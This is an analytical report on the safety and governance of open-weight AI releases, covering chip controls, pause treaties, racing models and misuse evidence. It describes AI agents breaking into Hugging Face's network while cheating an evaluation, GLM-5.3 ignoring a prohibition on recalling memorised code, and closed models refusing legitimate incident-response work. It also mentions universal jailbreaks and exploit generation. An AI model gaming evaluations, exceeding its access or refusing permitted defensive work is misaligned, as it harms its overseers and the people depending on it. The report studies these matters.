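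In later tests by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks for six releases of Firefox (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The results suggest that the hardening left the dangerous ability largely intact.

Some of GLM-5.3's scores may overstate how well it finds unknown flaws. When Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code, the model recalled the original code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. It kept doing so after they explicitly forbade it. This matters less for the Firefox attacks, since the fixes were probably too recent for the model to have memorised.

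Weak safeguards also have a benefit, because a safeguard that nobody could remove would block defenders as well as attackers. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after leading American models had refused to help.

### Releasing a model in stages

Z.ai's delay was a brief staged release, in which a developer gives a few people access to a model before releasing the weights to everyone. The developer can watch how these people use the model, improve its safeguards or decide not to release the weights. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

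A developer could also let only approved users download the weights, but this works only if every one of them keeps the files secret. Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later.

Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, published a fuller proposal in November 2026. Their framework sorts models into three zones:

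- **Green:** even a deliberately altered version would pose an acceptable risk, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers.
- **Red:** the model crosses a defined danger line, so the developer suspends the release.

A developer chooses the zone by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The framework recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, not by how it behaves as published. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

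This is a sensible rule, but the framework leaves the final decision to the overall judgement of the developer who wants to publish. It cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. It also calls worst-case tests like the one OpenAI did for gpt-oss a necessary step, but Z.ai has published none for GLM-5.3.

The technical methods also lag behind the proposals. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues listed 16 open problems in five areas: curating training data, making models resist tampering, testing them after tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them once they have spread. On training data, they ask how the benefits of filtering vary between kinds of harm, how to filter text in many languages for very large models, and whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless documents. The last question looks especially urgent given GLM-5.3's unexpected progress at hacking.

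### One careless developer

Even a perfect safeguard protects only the model that has it. If one developer publishes an equally capable model without protection, attackers will use that one. Suppose five companies publish frontier-class weights, and each independently has a 90% chance of protecting its next model properly. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that attackers get at least one unprotected model. They would get another chance with every new generation.

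Restraint still gives defenders more time. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, people who wanted an open-weight model with strong hacking skills would have had to wait about ten weeks for K3.1 Pro. Defenders with access to a good model could have fixed many vulnerabilities in that time. Restraint matters more when the careless developer is well behind the careful ones, because attackers then have to use a weaker model.

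Releases are usually judged by how much danger they add to that of models already available, which makes the problem worse. Once one dangerous model is available, the next developer can truthfully argue that its own adds little, as OpenAI could when gpt-oss turned out to be about as good at biology as its open-weight rivals. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would prevent each release from justifying the next. But a company that kept to such a limit alone would lose users to the others, and most of the danger would remain.

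## Which safety arguments assume that few developers hold the technology, and do they survive open release?

Five common arguments about AI safety assume that only a few organisations hold the most capable systems. One is that developers can see how their models are used and stop misuse, which no longer holds for most people's use of a model once its weights are published. Publication also gives defenders less warning. Chip controls and agreements to pause can still limit the next training run, but they do little about models already downloaded. It is less certain whether free weights make developers race harder.

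Some safety arguments assume only that few organisations can train frontier models, and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's weights hardly changed that. Other arguments assume that developers keep control of their models. Shortly before the release, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that most thinking about AI policy and safety rests on this control, since a small number of companies run closed models and somebody can therefore intervene in the model or in the service around it. He expected the release to "completely change this", which is too sweeping given the arguments that depend only on who can train the models.

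| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The developer runs every copy of its model. It can see misuse and cut users off. | The public can use a powerful model at acceptable risk. |
| Warning time | The biggest spenders reach dangerous abilities first. Others need time to follow. | Defenders can prepare before most attackers have the same abilities. |
| Chips | Frontier AI needs many specialised chips. Few firms make them, and governments can find and count them. | Governments can control frontier AI by controlling chips. |
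| Treaty | A pause works only if every capable developer keeps to it. A few parties can check on one another. | A pause is feasible while capable developers are few. |
| Racing | Developers cut safety to finish first. More competitors mean more pressure to do so. | Fewer developers at the frontier means less danger. |

### Watching users and cutting them off

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that a developer can let people use a model without giving them the file. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those rules.

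GPT-3 was an early example. OpenAI treated some uses as safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, including social media posts, case by case. Because every request went through its servers, OpenAI could check whether customers followed the rules, block those who didn't, and change the rules later.

Publishing only part of a model is a poor safeguard. In 2019 Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they released it without the code needed to generate text. People who found replacement code online could use the whole chatbot, and everyone else couldn't use it at all. Shevlane concludes that no amount of disclosure gives users enough to do good with a model but too little to do harm.

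Releasing the weights breaks the assumption that the developer runs every copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that safety tests also lose much of their value, because each test covers one particular file. Other people then fine-tune that file, merge it with other models, compress it or connect it to software tools, and nobody has to test the result.

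Hosts keep some control because most people use K3 through them, but users can choose the least careful host. The hosting argument therefore still partly holds for someone who needs thousands of copies at once, but barely holds for someone who needs one.

Hosting doesn't fully contain a closed model's abilities either. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of requests per user, to stop people from training a copy on the model's answers. Per-account limits would not stop copying spread across many accounts, such as the roughly 24,000 fraudulent ones that Anthropic reported.

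### How much warning defenders get

The developers that spend the most tend to reach new abilities first, so they should also encounter new dangers first. Pilz, Heim and Brown use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people.

During this period, the leading developer can test its model and warn the government, which can tighten controls on things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment or made-to-order DNA. The leader can also use its model to help defenders. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

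The basic version of this argument assumes that people can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop that assumption later in the paper and warn that publishing a model's parameters spreads its abilities immediately and irreversibly. If the leading developer published its best model, the critical period would end on the day of release.

In practice, the leading developers keep their best models closed and developers some months behind them release open weights, so defenders get about as much warning as the lag between the two. AISI estimates this lag at four to seven months for hacking and treats it as the time defenders have to prepare. Open releases may not shorten the wait much for well-funded attackers who could train a model themselves, but they cut it from about six years to months for a group with $100,000.

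A few months may be enough to repair a web browser that updates itself, but probably not the old software in many hospitals and factories, whose owners update it slowly or not at all. In biology, extra time may not help. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent model for predicting protein structures might not yield a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. If no defence exists, the only protection is to keep the ability to design such agents from spreading.

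The warning also depends on the leading developer noticing the danger and telling somebody. Pilz and colleagues caution that developers may miss dangerous abilities if they don't test rigorously, and that some abilities may become apparent only once the model is widely available.

Defenders still have an advantage after a release, because the leading companies have better models than the published ones and enough chips to run far more copies of them. This could matter a good deal in software, where both sides are looking for the same flaws.

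### Counting chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms:

- **Detectability:** Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world were as large in 2023 as the one Microsoft used to train GPT-4.
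- **Excludability:** Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and two people can't use the same computing power at the same time.
- **Quantifiability:** Officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- **Concentrated supply:** Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. One company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, with machines that only ASML could supply.

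A government could use this information to see who can train a frontier model, direct chips towards projects it favours, and enforce safety rules.

Sastry and colleagues rate chips high on detectability, quantifiability, excludability and concentration of supply. They rate a trained model high only on concentration of supply, medium on excludability, and low on the other two. Open release lowers the ratings for excludability and concentration of supply. Few organisations can produce a model like K3, but anyone who has downloaded the files can supply copies, and nobody can stop a determined person from getting one.

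The paper anticipates this problem. It notes that running one copy of a model takes relatively little computing power, so officials would struggle to find every copy once somebody had shared or stolen the weights. It therefore argues for regulating development as well as use. An open release makes control over training more important, because chip controls can do much less after the release.

The same holds for enforcement. A regulator can ask a cloud company to switch off a harmful system on the company's servers, but if the system runs on a privately owned machine, the regulator has to find that machine first. Large users remain visible, since running 10,000 K3 agents takes thousands of chips. A compressed copy of GLM-5.3, however, fits on a single desktop machine.

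So the premise about needing many chips still holds for training and large-scale use, but not for small-scale use. A government that wanted to keep K3's weights from the public had to act before Moonshot published them, ideally while the company was still training the model. The American export controls in force at the time did not prevent the training run, though stricter or better enforced controls might have.

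### Agreements to pause

In theory, a pause should be easier to arrange when there are few parties and all have a lot at stake. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up the leader's advances, which account for 81% of its progress at the start. This help runs out as the gap closes, so the follower would need twelve months, not six, to catch a leader that had stopped.

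Either country might secretly restart, so each has to monitor the other. In Gan's example, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a follower that broke the agreement would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted:

1. At the start, catching up takes 12 months.
2. After 18.9 months of pause, it takes 6.89 months. Beyond this point, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating.
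3. After 24 months, it takes 5.74 months.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to start one. Gan assumed most of these numbers for illustration, so the results don't predict how long a real pause would last. They are useful for showing that an agreement gets harder to maintain as the parties become more alike. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

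Published weights narrow the gap between developers outside a pause agreement and those inside it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That developer can now start with K3's weights and technical report. It would still need a large training run of its own to get beyond K3, but it might catch up sooner than estimated.

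Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. K3's main run used an estimated 12 to 25 times the upper limit, so the agreement would ban a successor trained at the same scale. Scher and colleagues expect the limits to be enforceable because such runs need thousands of expensive chips.

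The limits have less effect on a model that is already public. Training K3 further takes about 6 × 104.2 billion FLOP per token. If the agreement counted only the new operations, anyone could use

10²² ÷ (6 × 104.2 billion) ≈ 16 billion tokens

without asking permission. That is more than the 10 billion tokens assumed earlier for teaching the model a missing dangerous subject.

The proposal also bans groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for K3's 1,560 gigabytes of files, so much of the work with K3 would have to move into monitored buildings. GLM-5.3 needs about 377 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so it would fit on six H100s and could still run outside those buildings.

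The agreement is meant to let people keep using today's AI, so running these models would not in itself break it. A pause would stop developers from training and publishing stronger models, but it could not restore safeguards to those already in circulation. Each new release before the pause also raises the level of capability that would remain publicly available during it.

### A model of the race

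*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study when competing teams would neglect safety. In its model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

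When µ is high, skill largely decides the race, but when µ is low, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by skimping on safety. The last quantity is enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e ÷ µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

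s = µ ÷ (e × n)

Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. If µ is at least e × n, no team gains by cutting corners, so every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table uses their formulas with enmity set to 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 5 | 5 teams, µ = 5 |
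|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

*Probability of disaster*

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

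### What free weights do to the race

Downloading K3 doesn't make a company one of the n teams. Free weights help newcomers somewhat to train a rival model, but competing at the frontier still costs billions of dollars a year, so the number of teams probably hasn't changed much.

The skill gap between teams may have changed more. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* argues that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, which makes the race closer. In the racing model, this resembles a fall in µ. When two teams know each other's capability, a fall in µ from 5 to 1 raises the risk from 10% to 42%, even if no new team joins.

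In Bostrom's example, making an AI system safe takes six months of extra work that can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and stay ahead. In a close race, a developer that stopped to do it would lose the lead to a less careful one. The same applies to safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

Bostrom was writing in 2017, mainly about publishing code and research continuously. Weights alone reveal less about how to train a model, though Moonshot has also published many of its methods. Anthropic makes a similar point about competition between countries. It expects companies in a close race to release models with less testing, and governments to avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. This argument supports the export controls Anthropic wants, but the reasoning doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

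Free weights could also slow the race by making it less profitable. Bostrom notes that companies invest in research partly because they expect to be the only ones selling the result for a while. If customers can soon get something nearly as good for free, investors may put less money into the next frontier model. Companies would still have some reasons to invest, since they learn by doing their own research, can profit before others copy it, and may sell something else that becomes more valuable, as Nvidia does with chips. Bostrom doesn't find a clear overall effect on the speed of progress.

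So far, competition from free models shows little sign of discouraging investment. Anthropic still plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, though nobody can observe whether it would have planned to spend even more without that competition.

The leading closed developers are also each other's closest rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic are level on general ability, so a company that paused for six months would lose its lead to another closed developer before an open-weight one. Open-weight releases would matter more to the race if the closed developers agreed to slow down together, because Moonshot and Z.ai would then be the ones catching up.

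### Misuse and loss of control

Open release affects malicious use of AI differently from loss of control. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, in which a person directs a model towards harm. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it.

Someone who wants to misuse AI needs only access to a capable enough model, which a release provides. People can lose control to an AI far more capable than today's only if somebody first builds one, which for now takes a huge training run. Publishing K3 did not give anyone the chips for such a run. A release therefore weakens the hosting and warning-time arguments most. It weakens the chip, treaty and racing arguments less, because they are largely about building new systems.

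The separation is less secure if downloaded models can help build the next ones. According to Clark, Moonshot had K3 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips, and the compiler matched or beat established tools on the tasks tested. K3 also designed a chip to run a very small AI model, in a 48-hour run without human help. Clark noted that Moonshot didn't mention using any of this in production, though the company says an early version of K3 did most of its kernel optimisation.

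Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much difference such help could make. In the model, the speed of research is proportional to the productivity the AI provides times the square root of the computing power used for research. A group with the same AI as a leading company but a hundredth of its computing power would work at a tenth of the speed.

Gan also assumes that research goes ten times faster with an AI that outperforms top human experts than with one that only automates machine-learning engineering. If someone published the more capable system, the group with a hundredth of the computing power could advance as fast as the leading company did with the less capable one.

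No such system is available to download, and Gan assumed both the tenfold factor and the square root. The leading company would still be ahead, since it could use the same system with a hundred times the computing power. But its lead does little to reduce the danger if the danger is that anyone could reach a certain level of ability, and the need for a large training run is a barrier to that only as long as AI doesn't make the run much smaller.

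A second weakness is that people can run downloaded models in riskier ways than the developer would. Toh and Jain propose a five-step scale of autonomy, from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources, start other agents and change how they are deployed. Whoever runs a downloaded model can move it up this scale by connecting it to more tools and removing human checks.

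With enough users, even rare failures become likely. Suppose each unsupervised set-up had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a serious loss of control, independently of the others. Ten set-ups in one company would carry a combined yearly risk of about 0.01%, and ten thousand around the world would carry a risk of nearly 10%. Real failures wouldn't be fully independent, because the copies share flaws. A year with any failure would therefore be somewhat less likely, but many copies would be more likely to fail together.

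Nobody could shut down every copy of K3, but a runaway copy would need a machine with far more capacity than an ordinary laptop. Smaller models could run on more machines. For today's models, misuse is probably still the greater danger of release, but the danger from runaway copies will grow relative to it as models get better at working alone and need less hardware.

### If the few race anyway

A sceptic might say that open releases have done little to reduce safety, because keeping the technology in a few hands never made it as safe as expected. The few companies that could build frontier models raced each other anyway, and some of their leaders did so while warning of disaster. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10% to 25%. They report that Elon Musk joined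 the race believing it would happen without him, and they call this a collective action problem, in which each company may prefer that everyone slow down but none wants to do it alone.

The racing model supports the sceptic up to a point. Two teams that know each other's capability have a 42% chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1. Cutting enmity to 0.1 lowers this to 10%. With five teams at that lower enmity, the chance is 22%, about half that of the two more hostile teams. Having few competitors helps, but how badly each wants the others to lose can matter more. Bostrom suggests that developers could reduce this hostility by credibly promising to share the benefits of advanced AI. Publishing weights might be a small step in that direction, though Moonshot's releases have done little to ease its relations with Anthropic.

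The objection is weaker against the hosting and warning-time arguments, because closed developers have used the control that concentration gave them. Anthropic let defenders use Mythos Preview while keeping it from the general public, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that encouraged self-harm. These measures were imperfect and partly served the companies' own interests, but no developer can take them for a model whose weights it has already released.

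The companies' behaviour shows that a small number of competitors will not stop voluntarily. Governments might still make them stop through a treaty, which would be easier with a handful of developers than with dozens. If governments wait until downloaded models have made frontier training much cheaper, they will have far more parties to persuade and far more machines to inspect.

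## Is it safer for many to hold the weights than for a few companies?

Nobody can yet say whether wide release makes people safer from hacking. Published weights helped at least one company investigate an attack, and researchers have shown that they can also make attacks on browser users cheap, but there is little public record of serious harm from them. For biological weapons, it is probably safer for only a few companies to hold the weights, because defences take much longer to build than attacks. Wide release protects people from losing a model when a company or government changes its mind, but it does much less to spread control over the next model.

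### The case for wide release

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of distillation. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations responded with the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. PPC Land reports that 77 organisations had signed by 27 July. The list later grew to more than 200.

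The signatories argue that closed models leave a few providers in control of a critical technology, and that each provider is a single point of failure. Free weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one. They also create competition among chip makers, cloud companies and application developers, and let customers keep control of their data and change suppliers.

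The signatories expect attackers to use advanced AI in any case, so they want defenders to have comparable models. They add that outside researchers can examine an open-weight model and develop safeguards for it, while a closed one can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They accept that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace.

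Inspection has been useful. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure what Llama and Qwen models would do without their safeguards only because Meta and Alibaba had published the weights. But the signatories' comparison with open-source software only partly holds, because nobody can read a model's weights and correct a fault the way a programmer can with a line of code. Fixing a weakness usually means retraining the model, and people who have the old copy may never replace it.

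Outsiders can also find many flaws in closed models. When FAR.AI tested two of them, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, it discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred, according to The Next Web. A universal jailbreak is a trick that works on many kinds of request. xAI and Google can still block these jailbreaks.

### What the signatories sell

Most of the companies that signed have something to gain. Nvidia gains from free models because it sells chips. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that the people who run these models could become Nvidia's main customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on it, partly by designing their own chips. Amazon and CoreWeave, which also signed, rent out computing power. Replit sells AI tools for building software but doesn't make its own models, and its president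 told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices.

OpenAI and Google signed too, although they keep their best models closed. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may worry about the government deciding which models companies can offer. Signing was also easy, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything. Some signatories, such as Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, are non-profits with less money at stake. No major Chinese developer signed, and Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that the letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot.

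Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. It sells access to closed models, so its doubts about open ones also suit its business. But in a post for Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

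These interests don't settle that disagreement. Nvidia would sell more chips whether or not free models made anyone safer.

### Access that nobody can withdraw

In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns. Noqta (2026) reports that the security researcher Niels Provos used the sudden loss of Fable as a cautionary example in an essay that month. Provos argued that people who run an open-weight model on their own systems can stay on the same version, record its full reasoning for later checks, and keep using it regardless of what a politician orders.

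This is an advantage for an organisation with its own servers. But most people use K3 through a host, and a government can order a host to stop offering it. A government can also forbid companies to use a model. Amodei objects that banning American businesses from using a model would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Published weights therefore protect people most fully from political orders if they are willing to break the law.

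### What poorer countries gain

Many countries cannot train a frontier model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which cloud companies rent out computing power, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. Elsewhere, a hospital or ministry typically has to run a limited model on ordinary servers or send its data abroad. Small open-weight models improve the first option, and local programmers can adapt them to the country's languages and laws.

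Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, also argues that restrictions can move risk to places where regulators see less of it. If people can't get a model legally and have no supervised alternative, they may turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies or providers with weaker oversight. In one case, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

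Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but they concern chip controls and workplace rules, so they don't show what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights. Models already released would keep circulating, as Gomes expects, but people could share copies of a new model only if somebody leaked or stole its weights.

### The case against

A developer that holds back a model can still publish it later, while one that publishes can't change its mind. This difference favours waiting when the developer is unsure how dangerous the model is. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that the model would enable some serious harm, and three more months of testing would reveal whether it does. If b is the benefit the public gets from the model each month and L is the loss if the harm occurs, waiting is better when

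0.05 × L > 3 × b

or when L is more than 60 times b. The harm would have to outweigh five years of the model's benefits. Many kinds of fraud might not reach that level, but a pandemic easily would. (The sum assumes that the tests would give a reliable answer, which is optimistic.)

Attackers may also adapt faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a ransomware crew, which locks victims' files and demands payment, can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. If the hospital needs six months to replace a vulnerable system, the crew can try 26 approaches in the meantime. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, counters that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His argument applies best to software that updates itself everywhere at once, while Papadatos's applies best to equipment that somebody has to test and replace by hand.

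Biology could be worse. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even if everything went as well as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. The same model would help researchers design a vaccine, but they would still need to test, manufacture and distribute it.

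If open-weight models overtook closed ones, defenders would also lose the months of warning they get while the leading developers hold back their best models.

### Comparing a release with what people could already do

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines. They said an analysis should also count defences, including new ones that people could build in response. They reviewed the research on misuse and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so their review doesn't show that the risk is small.

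Defences can offset a large increase in the number of attackers, but only if they improve a lot. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. If a release leads to five times as many attempts, defenders have to cut the success rate by 80% to keep the number of successful attacks from rising.

Open-weight models have become much more capable since 2024, and there is now better evidence on at least one kind of attack. Software makers often publish a security fix before users receive the update, a delay called the patch gap. During that time, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and attack people who still have the old version.

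In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use the gap to attack Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. For each version, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. It produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a person who only visited a malicious web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other host refused the work, which the researchers described as a security exercise.

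The figure of about $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each version. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome without success.

The table applies the six steps that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues recommend to this case:

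| Step | Attacks based on published Firefox fixes |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone attacks users before they receive a fix that is already public |
| Existing risk | Experts could do this slowly, and some closed models could do it quickly |
| Existing defences | Updates, the browser's internal protections, and closed developers' safeguards |
| Evidence of added risk | A free model succeeded against six versions out of six |
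| Ease of new defences | Fairly easy for a browser that can ship fixes faster, harder for software that people rarely update |
| Uncertainty | Researchers did this in a test environment, and the same approach failed on Chrome |

The second step is the hardest to settle. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could build 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that Anthropic's public models could build some with their safeguards off. This result can't be compared directly with six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch AI's researchers counted whole versions, which may each contain many fixes. But a closed model clearly had the ability first. Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports similar totals for the two models on another test, in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview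 in 56.

GLM-5.3 therefore greatly expanded the AI capabilities available to ordinary criminals, though it added little to what the best AI could do. Outsiders couldn't use Mythos Preview, and they had to get past the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. For this kind of attack, the marginal risk was no longer negligible, though it could shrink again. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has fixed a second flaw that the most recent attacks depended on, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

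Defenders have also been using AI, mostly closed models, to find and fix vulnerabilities. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Publishing a vulnerability usually means that somebody can fix it. But until users install the fix, an attacker with GLM-5.3 can use it as a clue to the vulnerability, so fixes help most where users update quickly.

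### When Hugging Face needed an open-weight model

In July 2026 an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network and spent a weekend moving through it. The company's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. The attacker had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and staff wanted AI to help them work out what had happened.

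The staff investigating the attack first tried leading closed models, but the safeguards blocked their requests. The requests had to include real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or other sensitive data left the company.

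Hugging Face didn't know at first which model was behind the attack. Forlini reports that OpenAI later confirmed its own models had carried it out while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. A closed developer had lost control of its agents, other closed models had refused to help the victim, and a Chinese open-weight model had helped instead. The incident is a strong example for the signatories, which included Hugging Face.

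This is only one case, and GLM-5.2 helped explain the attack after monitoring software had detected it. Closed developers could also make exceptions for defenders whose identities they have verified, but those defenders would have to send their data to another company during an emergency. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

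Closed access can help defenders on a larger scale. The organisations that Anthropic invited to use Mythos Preview found roughly four times as many vulnerabilities as Z.ai credits to its GLM models. But Anthropic chose who could take part, and a small company that no developer invites has a better chance of getting help from a free model, if it can afford a machine to run it.

### What harm has anyone recorded?

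Most of the strongest evidence about open-weight models comes from tests. These include the attacks on Firefox and Anthropic's experiments with GLM-5.3, neither of which harmed anyone. Fasano and colleagues concluded from the GLM-5.3 experiments that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people.

Criminals are certainly interested in open-weight models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant found hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. That is evidence of intent, and perhaps of some experimenting, but it doesn't identify a victim. Axios also reported in August that the security company Dream had found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. This doesn't establish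 that the attack used an open-weight model, because an agent is software built around a model, and open-source agent software can run on a closed one.

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of technology, had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with a plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. These figures cover AI in general, so they don't measure the harm from open-weight models. They also don't show that the deaths depended on AI, since some attackers could have found the same information elsewhere or gone ahead without it. The organisation also tested 27 models, most of them open-weight, and found that about a third of the answers gave meaningful help to someone planning violence. Weak safeguards also appeared among the closed models.

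More ordinary crimes are better documented. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, but say there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

Nathan Lambert found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than five weeks after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but five weeks is a short time, and an attack can go unnoticed for longer.

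Published cases probably also understate the share of misuse that involves open-weight models, though nobody knows by how much. Closed developers can report the misuse they see, but no company has the logs of a private copy of GLM-5.3. Even Hugging Face couldn't tell which model its attacker had used from the 17,000 events it recorded.

### Does a release spread power?

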